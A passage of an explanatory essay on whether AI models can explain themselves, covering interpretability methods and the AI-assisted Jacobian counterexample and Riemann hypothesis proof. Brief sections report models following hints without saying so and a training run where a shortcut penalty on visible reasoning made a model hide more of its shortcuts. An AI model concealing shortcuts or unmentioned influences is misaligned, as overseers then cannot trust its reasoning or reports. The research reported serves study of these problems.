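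Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer (for example, a Claude model's in place of a GPT-5 model's). These helped nearly as much. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9 per cent of the predictor's mistakes, and those from other families removed 31.7 per cent. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

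Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model that has learned to give age a lot of weight in its diagnoses may also have learned to mention age when it writes about heart disease. Its explanations would then fit its decisions better than another model's explanations would, even if it had no access to its own computation.

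All these results concern questions with two possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that longer answers are harder to test. If a model says that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that the model's summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

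### Training a model to describe itself

If ordinary training doesn't teach a model to describe its own computation, researchers can try to teach it directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by experimenting on a model's internal activity and training the model to state the results.

In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B is given the words "Paris is the capital of", which it would normally complete with "France". The researchers replace part of its internal activity with the activity produced by "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and what it changes to. They then train the model on many such results to predict the outcome of new replacements. It got 5 per cent of them completely right before training and 64 per cent afterwards.

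In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". It had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Training raised its score from 9 to 83 per cent. This skill is useful because models often follow a hint without mentioning it.

Li and colleagues trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, in the same way to describe Qwen3-8B. It scored 54 per cent on the first task and 58 per cent on the second, so Qwen3-8B learned to describe itself better than Llama learned to describe it. Training changes a model, however, so a trained copy of Qwen3-8B was actually describing the original from before this training.

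This approach can teach only what researchers can already measure. To get a true account from Haiku of how it adds 36 and 59, researchers would first have to trace many sums and turn the findings into training examples. Li and colleagues also say that in high-stakes cases people should check a model's descriptions against more rigorous tests.

Training can also make a model's account less complete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that when a training run accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts, the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

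### Translating activations into words

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and train a second one to translate its activations, the numbers it computes internally, into English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes such models, called oracles, which answer questions in ordinary language. The researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input where words would normally go, and train it on questions whose answers they know, such as which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations.

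According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), oracles have recovered secret information that researchers had trained into a model. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so the activations may contain information that the oracle doesn't report.

An oracle also answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need questions. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Nobody has to supply a correct description, and the descriptions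 can mention things that the researchers hadn't thought of.

For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares two lists of numbers and doesn't show whether the description is true. In an extreme case, the first model might write "a recipe for lemon cake" whenever the text was about chemistry. If the second model learned that those words stood for chemistry, it could rebuild the activation perfectly from a false description.

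*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* provides some evidence of a milder version of this problem. In an early experiment it describes, descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes, like those researchers used on AlphaZero, were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations. A description can be enough to identify an activation while giving little information about it.

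The descriptions also contain errors that people can check. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that training doesn't make these errors less common. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Many different activations can fit the same description, so Chen changed the training to take account of the whole range of possible activations instead of a single best guess. This kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

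*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions can reveal knowledge that the model can't or won't state when asked. The tests use facts that researchers already know, such as a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was published. Changes to the method reduced the number of false claims, though longer training made some results worse.

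Even an accurate description would cover only one activation, from one layer at one point in the text. For 36 + 59, it might be "the sum is near 92" or "the answer ends in 5." To discover that Haiku combines the two, someone would have to collect descriptions from several places in the network, work out how they fit together, and intervene in the network to check.

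## The Jacobian conjecture: a short counterexample and its later explanation

Everyone knows why 36 plus 59 is 95, so only Haiku's method was puzzling. In July 2026 a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been an open question since 1939. This time both the answer and the method were puzzling. The counterexample takes three lines, and anyone who can multiply fractions can check a large part of it, but at first it was hard to see why it worked. Mathematicians have since explained it with little more than school algebra and have found many more counterexamples of the same kind.

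### Invertible near every point

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map sends $(x, y)$ to $(x,\ y + x^2)$. It bends the plane, but you can undo it by subtracting $x^2$ from the second number.

The Jacobian determinant of a map at a point is the factor by which the map magnifies a tiny region around that point. For the example above, it is 1 everywhere. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that two different points close to that point never land in the same place.

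Suppose a map is locally invertible everywhere. Could two points far apart still land in the same place? For functions in general they can. The slope of the exponential function $e^z$ is never zero, but among the complex numbers both $0$ and $2\pi i$ go to 1. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether polynomials are better behaved. The Jacobian conjecture is that they are: if the determinant of a polynomial map is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map undoes it. (Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero has to be constant, so the condition just means that the map is locally invertible everywhere.)

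The conjecture is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, notes that Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree two or less in any number of variables, and that Moh checked it for two variables up to degree 100. Pinchuk had also given a reason for doubt by finding a polynomial map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place, even though its determinant, while not constant, is never zero.

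### The map that Alpöge posted

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample in three variables on the social network X. He had found it with Claude Fable 5. If we write $u$ for $1+xy$, the map sends $(x, y, z)$ to three numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2,\\
F_2 &= y + 3xu^2 z + 3x(3u+1)\,y^2,\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

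Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture says that no two points can land in the same place. But take the point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$. With $x$ and $y$ both zero, $u$ is 1, which leaves $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Now take $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$. Here $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $u$ and $3u+1$ are both $-\tfrac12$, and

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= -\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,\\
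F_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0,\\
F_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Both points go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the map has no inverse. A third point, $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, goes there too, because changing the signs of $x$ and $y$ does not change $F_1$ and changes only the signs of $F_2$ and $F_3$, which are zero here.

The determinant takes longer to work out by hand but needs only ordinary calculus. The next day, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed both the determinant and the collision with a formal proof in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. The paper also extended the result to any larger number of variables by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case is still open.

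### Why checking it explains so little

These calculations prove that the conjecture is false but don't explain why. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification extremely quick but says that, presented this way, the construction looks like a "massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must vanish, which gives 1,329 conditions. The map has only 360 coefficients to choose, 120 for each of its three components.

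The count is a little pessimistic, because only $F_1$ has degree seven, while $F_2$ has degree six and $F_3$ has degree four. With these degrees, there are 679 conditions on 239 coefficients, which is still far too many conditions to expect a solution by luck.

But a count like this can't rule out a simple reason. The map that sends $(x, y, z)$ to $(x, y, z + x^7)$ also has degree seven and a constant determinant, and nobody finds that miraculous, because the map clearly only slides points up and down. Nobody yet had a way of seeing Alpöge's map that made its constant determinant equally clear.

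### Multiplying two polynomials

Tao described his post as a "digestion" exercise, which means reworking a correct result until people can see why it holds and use its ideas elsewhere. The full argument on his blog, What's new, starts from an operation that everyone learns at school. Take a linear polynomial and a quadratic one,

$$L = at + b, \qquad Q = ct^2 + dt + e,$$

and multiply them to get a cubic:

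$$LQ = ac\,t^3 + (ad+bc)\,t^2 + (ae+bd)\,t + be.$$

(Tao uses polynomials in two variables, but the coefficients are the same.) This is a polynomial map from the five numbers $a, b, c, d, e$ to the four coefficients of the cubic.

Multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic isn't one-to-one, because a typical cubic splits this way in three ways. For example, $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ is a quadratic times $t-1$, $t-2$ or $t-3$. So multiplication explains why several points land in the same place, which looked like an accident in Alpöge's formulas.

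There are also less interesting ways to get the same product, since you can double $L$ and halve $Q$. Tao removes this freedom and makes the map locally invertible with a single condition:

$$a^2e - abd + b^2c = 1.$$

The left-hand side is the resultant of $L$ and $Q$, which is zero exactly when they share a root. Doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ doubles the resultant, so only one choice of scale makes it 1.

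The condition also keeps the root of $L$ different from both roots of $Q$, which makes the map locally invertible. Suppose $L$ has the root 1 and $Q$ has the roots 2 and 3. If you change the cubic's coefficients slightly, its roots might become 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02, and you can still tell which came from $L$. If $L$ and $Q$ shared the root 1, a small change might produce roots at 0.99 and 1.01, and you couldn't tell which came from $L$.

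This gives a map that is locally invertible everywhere but sends three different points to the same point, without any mysterious cancellation. It isn't yet a counterexample, because the conjecture concerns ordinary space, where the coordinates can take any values independently, and here the five numbers have to satisfy an equation. The equation leaves a curved four-dimensional space, and Tao notes that this isn't just ordinary space in different coordinates.

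### A slice that turns out to be ordinary space

Tao fixes this by keeping only the cubics whose $t^2$ coefficient is 1, so that $ad + bc = 1$. These cubics have three free coefficients, so they form an ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs $L$ and $Q$ now have to satisfy two equations in five unknowns, and the set of solutions doesn't look like ordinary space.

If $a$ isn't zero, you can choose $b$ and $c$ freely and solve the equations for $d$ and $e$. If $a$ is zero, the equations become $bc = 1$ and $b^2c = 1$. Dividing the second by the first gives $b = 1$, so $c = 1$, and $d$ and $e$ are free. Fixing $a$ therefore always leaves exactly two free numbers, as fixing one coordinate does in ordinary space.

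It remains to find coordinates that work for both cases at once, without dividing by $a$. Because $b$ and $c$ are both 1 when $a$ is zero, they should be 1 plus multiples of $a$. Tao works out which multiples let $d$ and $e$ come out as polynomials. In Alpöge's letters, with $x$ standing for $a$, they are

$$b = 1 + xy, \qquad c = 1 - \tfrac32\,xy - \tfrac12\,x^2z.$$

Only $-\tfrac32$ works, because any other number would leave a term divided by $x$ in the formula for $e$. With this number, the choices of $x$, $y$ and $z$ correspond one-to-one with the pairs $L$ and $Q$.

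Multiplying $L$ by $Q$ in these coordinates gives Alpöge's map. $F_1$ is the constant term of the cubic $LQ$, $F_2$ is twice its $t$ coefficient, and $F_3$ is twice its $t^3$ coefficient. The expression $u = 1+xy$ keeps appearing in the map because it is the constant term of $L$.

The collision makes sense too. The output $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ stands for a cubic with no $t^3$ or $t$ term, $t^2 - \tfrac14$, and the three points are the three ways of splitting it:

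| Point | $L$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ | $1$ | $t^2 - \tfrac14$ |
| $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ | $t - \tfrac12$ | $t + \tfrac12$ |
| $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ | $-(t + \tfrac12)$ | $-(t - \tfrac12)$ |

Here, a polynomial missing its highest power counts as having a root at infinity. As $a$ shrinks to zero, the root of $at + b$ goes to infinity, so the constant 1, treated as a linear polynomial, has its root at infinity.

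A reader who has followed this far can produce new collisions without searching. They can take any cubic with three different roots and a $t^2$ coefficient of 1, split it in its three ways, adjust the scale and read off the coordinates. For example, $t(t-1)(t+2) = t^3 + t^2 - 2t$ gives the points $(-\tfrac12, 2, 36)$, $(\tfrac13, -4, 0)$ and $(\tfrac16, -4, -288)$. Alpöge's formulas send all three to $(0, -4, 2)$.

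The explanation also predicts that the map behaves differently when the cubic has a repeated root. If the cubic has a double root and a single root, $L$ must take the single one, because otherwise it would share a root with $Q$, so only one point maps to the corresponding output. If all three roots are equal, no point does. For example, $\tfrac13(t+1)^3$ has a $t^2$ coefficient of 1, and no point maps to its corresponding output, $(\tfrac13, 2, \tfrac23)$.

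As two roots come together, the resultant for the two corresponding splittings approaches zero. $L$ needs an ever larger scale to bring it back to 1, so two of the three points go to infinity. They can't merge, because that would make the determinant zero. Gao describes this escape to infinity as a loophole that the condition on the determinant never excluded. It is probably the shortest intuitive reason why the conjecture is false.

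### Why does this slice work?

Tao's account leaves one step as a calculation. If slices that differ only by a change of coordinates are counted as the same, there are three kinds, and only the kind he uses gives ordinary space. He wrote on 21 July that he did not have a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this.

Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, found exactly when it happens. Ignore the scale of the polynomials and write $L$ as $t - \rho$. For each position of the root $\rho$, including infinity, the possible quadratics form a plane with a line added at infinity. Two lines in this plane are forbidden. One contains the quadratics that share the root $\rho$:

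$$c\rho^2 + d\rho + e = 0.$$

The other contains those whose product with $L$ has no $t^2$ term, since no change of scale could then make that coefficient 1:

$$d - \rho c = 0.$$

A count shows how these lines have to be arranged. Suppose we do arithmetic modulo a prime number $q$, so that there are only $q$ numbers. The root has $q+1$ possible positions, and each plane has $q^2+q+1$ points. Removing two different lines leaves $q^2 - q$ points, but if the two lines coincide, $q^2$ points are left. If they coincide at $r$ positions, the total is

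$$(q+1-r)(q^2-q) + r\,q^2 = q^3 + (r-1)\,q.$$

Ordinary three-dimensional space has $q^3$ points, so the lines must coincide exactly once. In Tao's slice they coincide when the root of $L$ is at infinity, because both conditions then mean that $Q$ has no $t^2$ term. In the most typical kind of slice they never coincide, so the total is $q$ points short. In the third kind, the root cannot be at one of the positions.

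Van Dobben de Bruyn uses a more general version of this count. The harder half of the theorem is that a single coincidence is also enough if the degrees of the two conditions in $\rho$ differ by one, as they do here, where the degrees are two and one.

This proviso also explains why the trick works in three dimensions. With two linear factors, the map would have two dimensions, but the condition for sharing a root would have degree one, the same as the slice. With a linear factor and a cubic one, the map would have four dimensions and the degrees would be three and one. The degrees differ by one only with a linear factor and a quadratic one, which is the three-dimensional case. The same trick therefore fails in two dimensions, but this doesn't show that the conjecture is true there.

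This partly gives Tao the explanation he wanted. It turns his calculation into a rule and shows some of the reason the rule holds. The count is easy to follow, but the proof that one coincidence is enough relies on a series of steps from the geometry of surfaces, which most readers would have to take on trust.

### Who explained it first?

Andy Jiang explained the map before Tao did, in a comment posted on X on 20 July, one day after the announcement. Van Dobben de Bruyn credits this comment and says that Jiang also used AI to find the explanation. Jiang's account already included the condition that picks out the right kind of slice. Several mathematicians then worked on the one step that remained obscure and posted their own versions over the next few days.

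Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations, while Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *让张益唐苦熬7年的雅可比猜想，Fable 5竟一夜推翻证伪* (2026), Aaron Lou of OpenAI had an internal version of the company's Codex agent derive essentially the same counterexample without searching the web. Codex's write-up went from factoring cubics to a change of coordinates, the same order as Tao's argument.

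So machines seem to have supplied much of the explanation as well as the answer, which didn't happen with path identity or AlphaZero's chess. But Lou's experiment came after the announcement, when anyone writing a prompt knew there was a counterexample to find. People also did much of the simplifying. Jiang's version, as van Dobben de Bruyn retells it, involves a branched covering between projective spaces, and Tao rewrote the idea for readers who know little algebraic geometry.

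The same news report says that GPT-5.6 proposed a repaired conjecture, in which a map with a constant Jacobian determinant is invertible if none of its preimages disappear at infinity. Gao's background section shows that this statement already follows from standard facts about coverings.

### How did the model find it?

The explanation by factoring is about the solution, and there is almost nothing about the system. In his announcement, which Yates quotes in *Presenter's Friend*, Alpöge thanked a friend called Akhil (Akhil Mathew, according to Ramos and colleagues) for raising the question, and his "other close friend" Fable for working during the World Cup final. The rest of the post consisted of the map and the collision.

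According to SonOfLilit's forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, many people asked to see the model's reasoning, but none was published. SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct it by giving one copy of Fable the answer and asking it for hints that would lead there, then seeing whether a second copy could follow them. This may well give a reader some intuition, but it can't recover the original reasoning, because the first copy worked backwards from the answer.

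Asking Claude directly was no better. On the same forum, j2kun quotes a later chat in which Claude said it couldn't remember doing the work, but guessed that the starting point was "almost certainly" an old example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, which isn't a true counterexample because it involves division. Another user pointed out that a gap remains between Vitushkin's construction and a counterexample. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Its guess about Vitushkin is plausible, but there is no more reason to believe it than Haiku's story about carrying the 1.

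Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, asked in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how somebody could have found the map without AI.

The starting point was a remark by a former student, Stefan Maubach, about Alpöge's third component. It factors:

$$F_3 = x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2z).$$

No component of an invertible polynomial map factors, so one strategy is to choose a component that does and then look for two others that make the determinant constant. Van den Essen chose $x + x^2y + x^3z$ and assumed that the other two components contained $z$ only to the first power. He then made the simplest choice available at each stage, which soon left three unknown numbers instead of the hundreds of coefficients in the original count. The last unknown had to satisfy $9\lambda^2 + 12\lambda + 4 = 0$, which gives $\lambda = -\tfrac23$. The result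 is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

All of this is elementary, so somebody could have done it decades ago. But the choices look more natural in hindsight than they would have beforehand. Van den Essen admits thinking at first that extending such a simple polynomial was too much to hope for. Someone who didn't know a solution existed might have given up or made a different choice at several stages. The route shows how a person could have reached the map, but Fable may have taken a completely different one.

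### What people have done with the explanation

Some consequences follow from the counterexample even if nobody knows why it works. Adding unchanged variables to Alpöge's map gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The map also settles cases of the Dixmier conjecture, a related question about a series of algebras built from multiplication and differentiation. Mathematicians already knew how to turn a counterexample to one conjecture into a counterexample to the other, so the map refutes the general version of Dixmier's conjecture from the third algebra in the series onwards. The mailing-list thread *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)* (2026) noted this within days.

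Finding maps that work in a new way is a better test of practical understanding. The day after the announcement, Gallagher posted a recipe for three-variable counterexamples that send any chosen number of points, three or more, to a typical output. David Speyer then explained these maps with a second picture, which Gao describes in detail.

From a point outside a parabola you can draw two lines that touch it, and for more complicated curves there may be three or more. Let $w$ name a tangent line and let $\gamma$ be the distance to go along it, in suitable units. Speyer's map sends $(\gamma, w)$ to the point you reach. For Alpöge's example the curve is $(4w - 3w^2,\ w^2 - w^3)$, and the map is

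$$(\gamma, w) \mapsto (4w - 3w^2 + 2\gamma,\ \ w^2 - w^3 + \gamma w).$$

To find which tangent lines pass through a point $(X, Y)$, you eliminate $\gamma$ and get

$$w^3 - 2w^2 + Xw - 2Y = 0.$$

This is a cubic, so there are usually three tangent lines, and three points map to the same point. The map's Jacobian determinant is $2\gamma$, which is zero only on the curve. The rest of the construction adds a third variable and rescales everything so that the factors of $\gamma$ cancel. This makes the determinant constant and sends the points on the curve to infinity.

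The tangent picture is harder to understand than multiplying polynomials, but it is easier to vary. To build a map that sends four points to one, you start with a curve that has four tangent lines through a typical point. You also have to satisfy some extra conditions so that the final formulas are polynomials.

Gao extended the idea from curves to surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents. This gave new maps in four dimensions that send five or ten points to a typical output, and others in five dimensions that send six or twelve. Gao also proved that the two four-dimensional maps aren't three-dimensional examples with an unchanged variable added, even after polynomial changes of coordinates. So the explanation led to new examples, but they aren't a clean test of human understanding because Gao had help from AI. The main idea was Gao's, while Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs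 and the writing, and Codex helped to check and revise them.

Other work starts from a symmetry visible in the original formulas. If you multiply $x$ by a number and divide $y$ by that number and $z$ by its square, the three outputs change by the same factors in reverse order. Changing the signs of $x$ and $y$ is a special case. *Orbits and Fields of Definition for Graded Keller Maps* (2026) constructs counterexamples with other symmetries of this type. For any odd number from three up, there is a counterexample that sends that many points to a typical output.

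Gallagher's recipe came three days before Speyer's account of the tangent picture, so the picture can't have been its source. The clearest cases of people using an explanation on their own are van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem, which covers spaces of any dimension, and van den Essen's reconstruction.

Neither picture has settled the two-variable case, which *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) still listed as open in November. Van den Essen's strategy naturally suggests starting with $x + x^2y$, which factors and is simpler than the polynomial that worked, but it can't be a component of a two-variable counterexample. It has degree three, and Magnus proved in 1955 that a two-variable map with a constant determinant is invertible if either component has prime degree.

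## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof without an explanation

Levent Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was three lines long, and mathematicians explained it within days. Four months later he released a proof, about 17 million lines long, of the much more famous Riemann hypothesis. Computers have checked every step, but as of early December 2026 nobody has explained the central part of the argument.

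### What the hypothesis asserts about primes

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number $x$, roughly one number in $\ln x$ is prime, so you can estimate the number of primes below $x$ by adding up these chances. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of $x$. For a trillion, the usual form of this guarantee allows an error of about 1.1 million. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that no better general guarantee is possible.

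Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which adds up the reciprocals of all the whole numbers raised to a power $s$:

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

Leonhard Euler found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an illustrated introduction written by Claude Fable 5.2, explains why. The factor for 2 accounts for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the two gives every number built from twos and threes exactly once.

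Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to $x$. If the zero has real part $\beta$, the height of its wave grows like $x^\beta$. The hypothesis is that $\beta$ is always ½, so every wave grows like $\sqrt{x}$. The wave from a single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually be much larger than all the waves from zeros with real part ½. Computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros with real part ½ and no exceptions, but there could still have been an exception among the zeros they hadn't checked.

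### The release and the checks

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which deal with primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 3. He published the proof only in Lean, without a paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

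Alpöge had guided the work, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). He also acknowledged that he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

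- Is the formal statement right? It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement, and not one that merely looks similar? Two independent programs compared them and found that they matched.
- Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean? Several other checkers accepted it too, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

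Other mathematicians ran their own checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists results from the day of the release. One independent checker got through the whole proof in 28 minutes. At the University of Waterloo, Michael Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem could be false only if several separately written programs made compatible mistakes, or if everybody misread a statement that fits on two lines.

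So the hypothesis is true, but McBurnett reports that Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In one sense the files contain all the reasons, but nobody could yet pick out the few ideas that matter and show why they work.

### How long is the proof?

Reported lengths of the proof range from hundreds of pages to millions of lines because the reports describe different texts. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives most of the figures for the published texts.

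| Text | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | about 17 million lines in 175,187 files | complete and checked |
| Unpublished write-up in English | 250,000 or 60,000 pages | never released |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | draft with gaps |
| Shorter Lean proof, readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 lines | complete and checked |
| Shorter Lean proof, compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 lines in 794 files | complete and checked |

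The figure of 250,000 pages comes from Alpöge's note. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called it a joke and admitted making the document long on purpose. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages. A 940-page draft that also appeared on 20 November is a different argument, by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

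Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted the shorter proof five days after the original. It proves the same five theorems. The title of its repository, lsernau's *grh-lean*, calls it "a short Lean 4 proof", and it is short compared with the original, at less than half a per cent of the length. Most of the original code was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed.

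The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. Removing repetition shortens a proof, but readers also need meaningful names, intermediate results and comments, which lengthen it. Even the compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page.

Other people drew maps of the proof, such as *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, which shows each original file as a rectangle that readers can click to see the code. The map can show which areas of mathematics take up the most space, but the largest area needn't be the most important. An automatic classifier assigned the area labels, which agreed with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time.

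### The proof in three sentences

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the proof, condenses the argument into three sentences. In plain words, they are:

1. A weighted count of the primes never rises far above its expected value over certain very long stretches of numbers.
2. If there were a zero to the right of ½, the count would have to rise further than that somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero.
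3. Zeros to the left of ½ are mirror images of zeros to the right, so there are none on the left either.

A reader can work out a small case of the weighted count by hand. Choose a number $y$ and list the primes and powers of primes up to it. Each number $n$ on the list contributes $y/n - 1$ times $\ln p$, where $p$ is the prime that $n$ is a power of. For $y = 10$ the list is 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the contributions add up to 9.114. The expected value is

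$$y \ln y - (1+\gamma)\,y + \ln 2\pi,$$

where $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This comes to 9.092, so the count is about 0.02 too high. The Riemann hypothesis allows a difference of up to about $0.046\sqrt{y}$, which is 0.15 here.

The difference consists almost entirely of waves from the zeros. If one zero had real part 0.6, its wave would grow like $y^{0.6}$. The proof shows that the count exceeds its expected value by at most $y^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as you like. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, this bound is $y^{0.545}$, which the wave would eventually exceed.

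The proof needs an upper bound but no lower bound, because waves rise as much as they fall. If something averages out to zero and never goes far above it, it can't spend much time far below it.

The ceiling doesn't have to hold everywhere either, only on stretches from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for example from 10,000 to a million. There are suitable values of $Y$ as large as you like. The wave from the lowest zero repeats each time $y$ grows by 56 per cent, so the stretch in this example contains about ten full cycles, including their peaks, and later stretches contain more.

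Other waves could still cancel a peak, so the proof uses a piece of calculus called the Mellin transform to separate the waves by frequency. It also adds together related counts of primes, with weights that stop the wave in question from disappearing.

### Where the explanation runs out

Someone who has read this far can answer some questions about the proof that the three sentences don't mention. For example, what would a weaker ceiling have shown? If the ceiling had been $y^{0.7}$, the same argument would have ruled out only the zeros to the right of 0.7. (Even that would have been a sensation, because nobody had managed it for any number below 1.)

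But they couldn't say why the count stays under the ceiling, which is nearly the whole problem. For the zeta function alone, the ceiling and the Riemann hypothesis imply each other, so the first sentence puts the difficulty in a more convenient form without removing it. The atlas lists the tools used to prove the ceiling, but a reader who doesn't already know them learns only their names: long chains of "theta lifts", Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, and bounds from Iwasawa theory.

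Many number theorists could go further and fill in much of the second sentence themselves, because the step from a ceiling to an absence of zeros resembles a theorem that Edmund Landau proved in 1905. The atlas also reports separate Lean checks of this part of the proof, with the ceiling as an assumption. If somebody finds a simpler reason for the ceiling, they can use the rest of the proof unchanged.

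Experts have had less success with the ceiling itself. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, covers only the zeta function and is meant to follow the style of classical number theory. It works through the simplest case of the construction in full. For the general case, it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, but proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for the missing parts.

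In the latest attempt, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, dated 2 December, Holtz (2026) derives the hypothesis from an average of a prime count at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. This is simpler than controlling every number in a long stretch, and it still detects any zero to the right of ½. Holtz expresses what remains as an estimate on a single space, but says the paper doesn't derive the arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can now read several good accounts of why the bound is enough, but they still have to trust Lean that it holds.

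Many mathematicians want to hear the rest. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Thorne researches Galois representations and automorphic forms, so he is better placed than most to explain the first sentence.

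### A possible picture behind the ceiling

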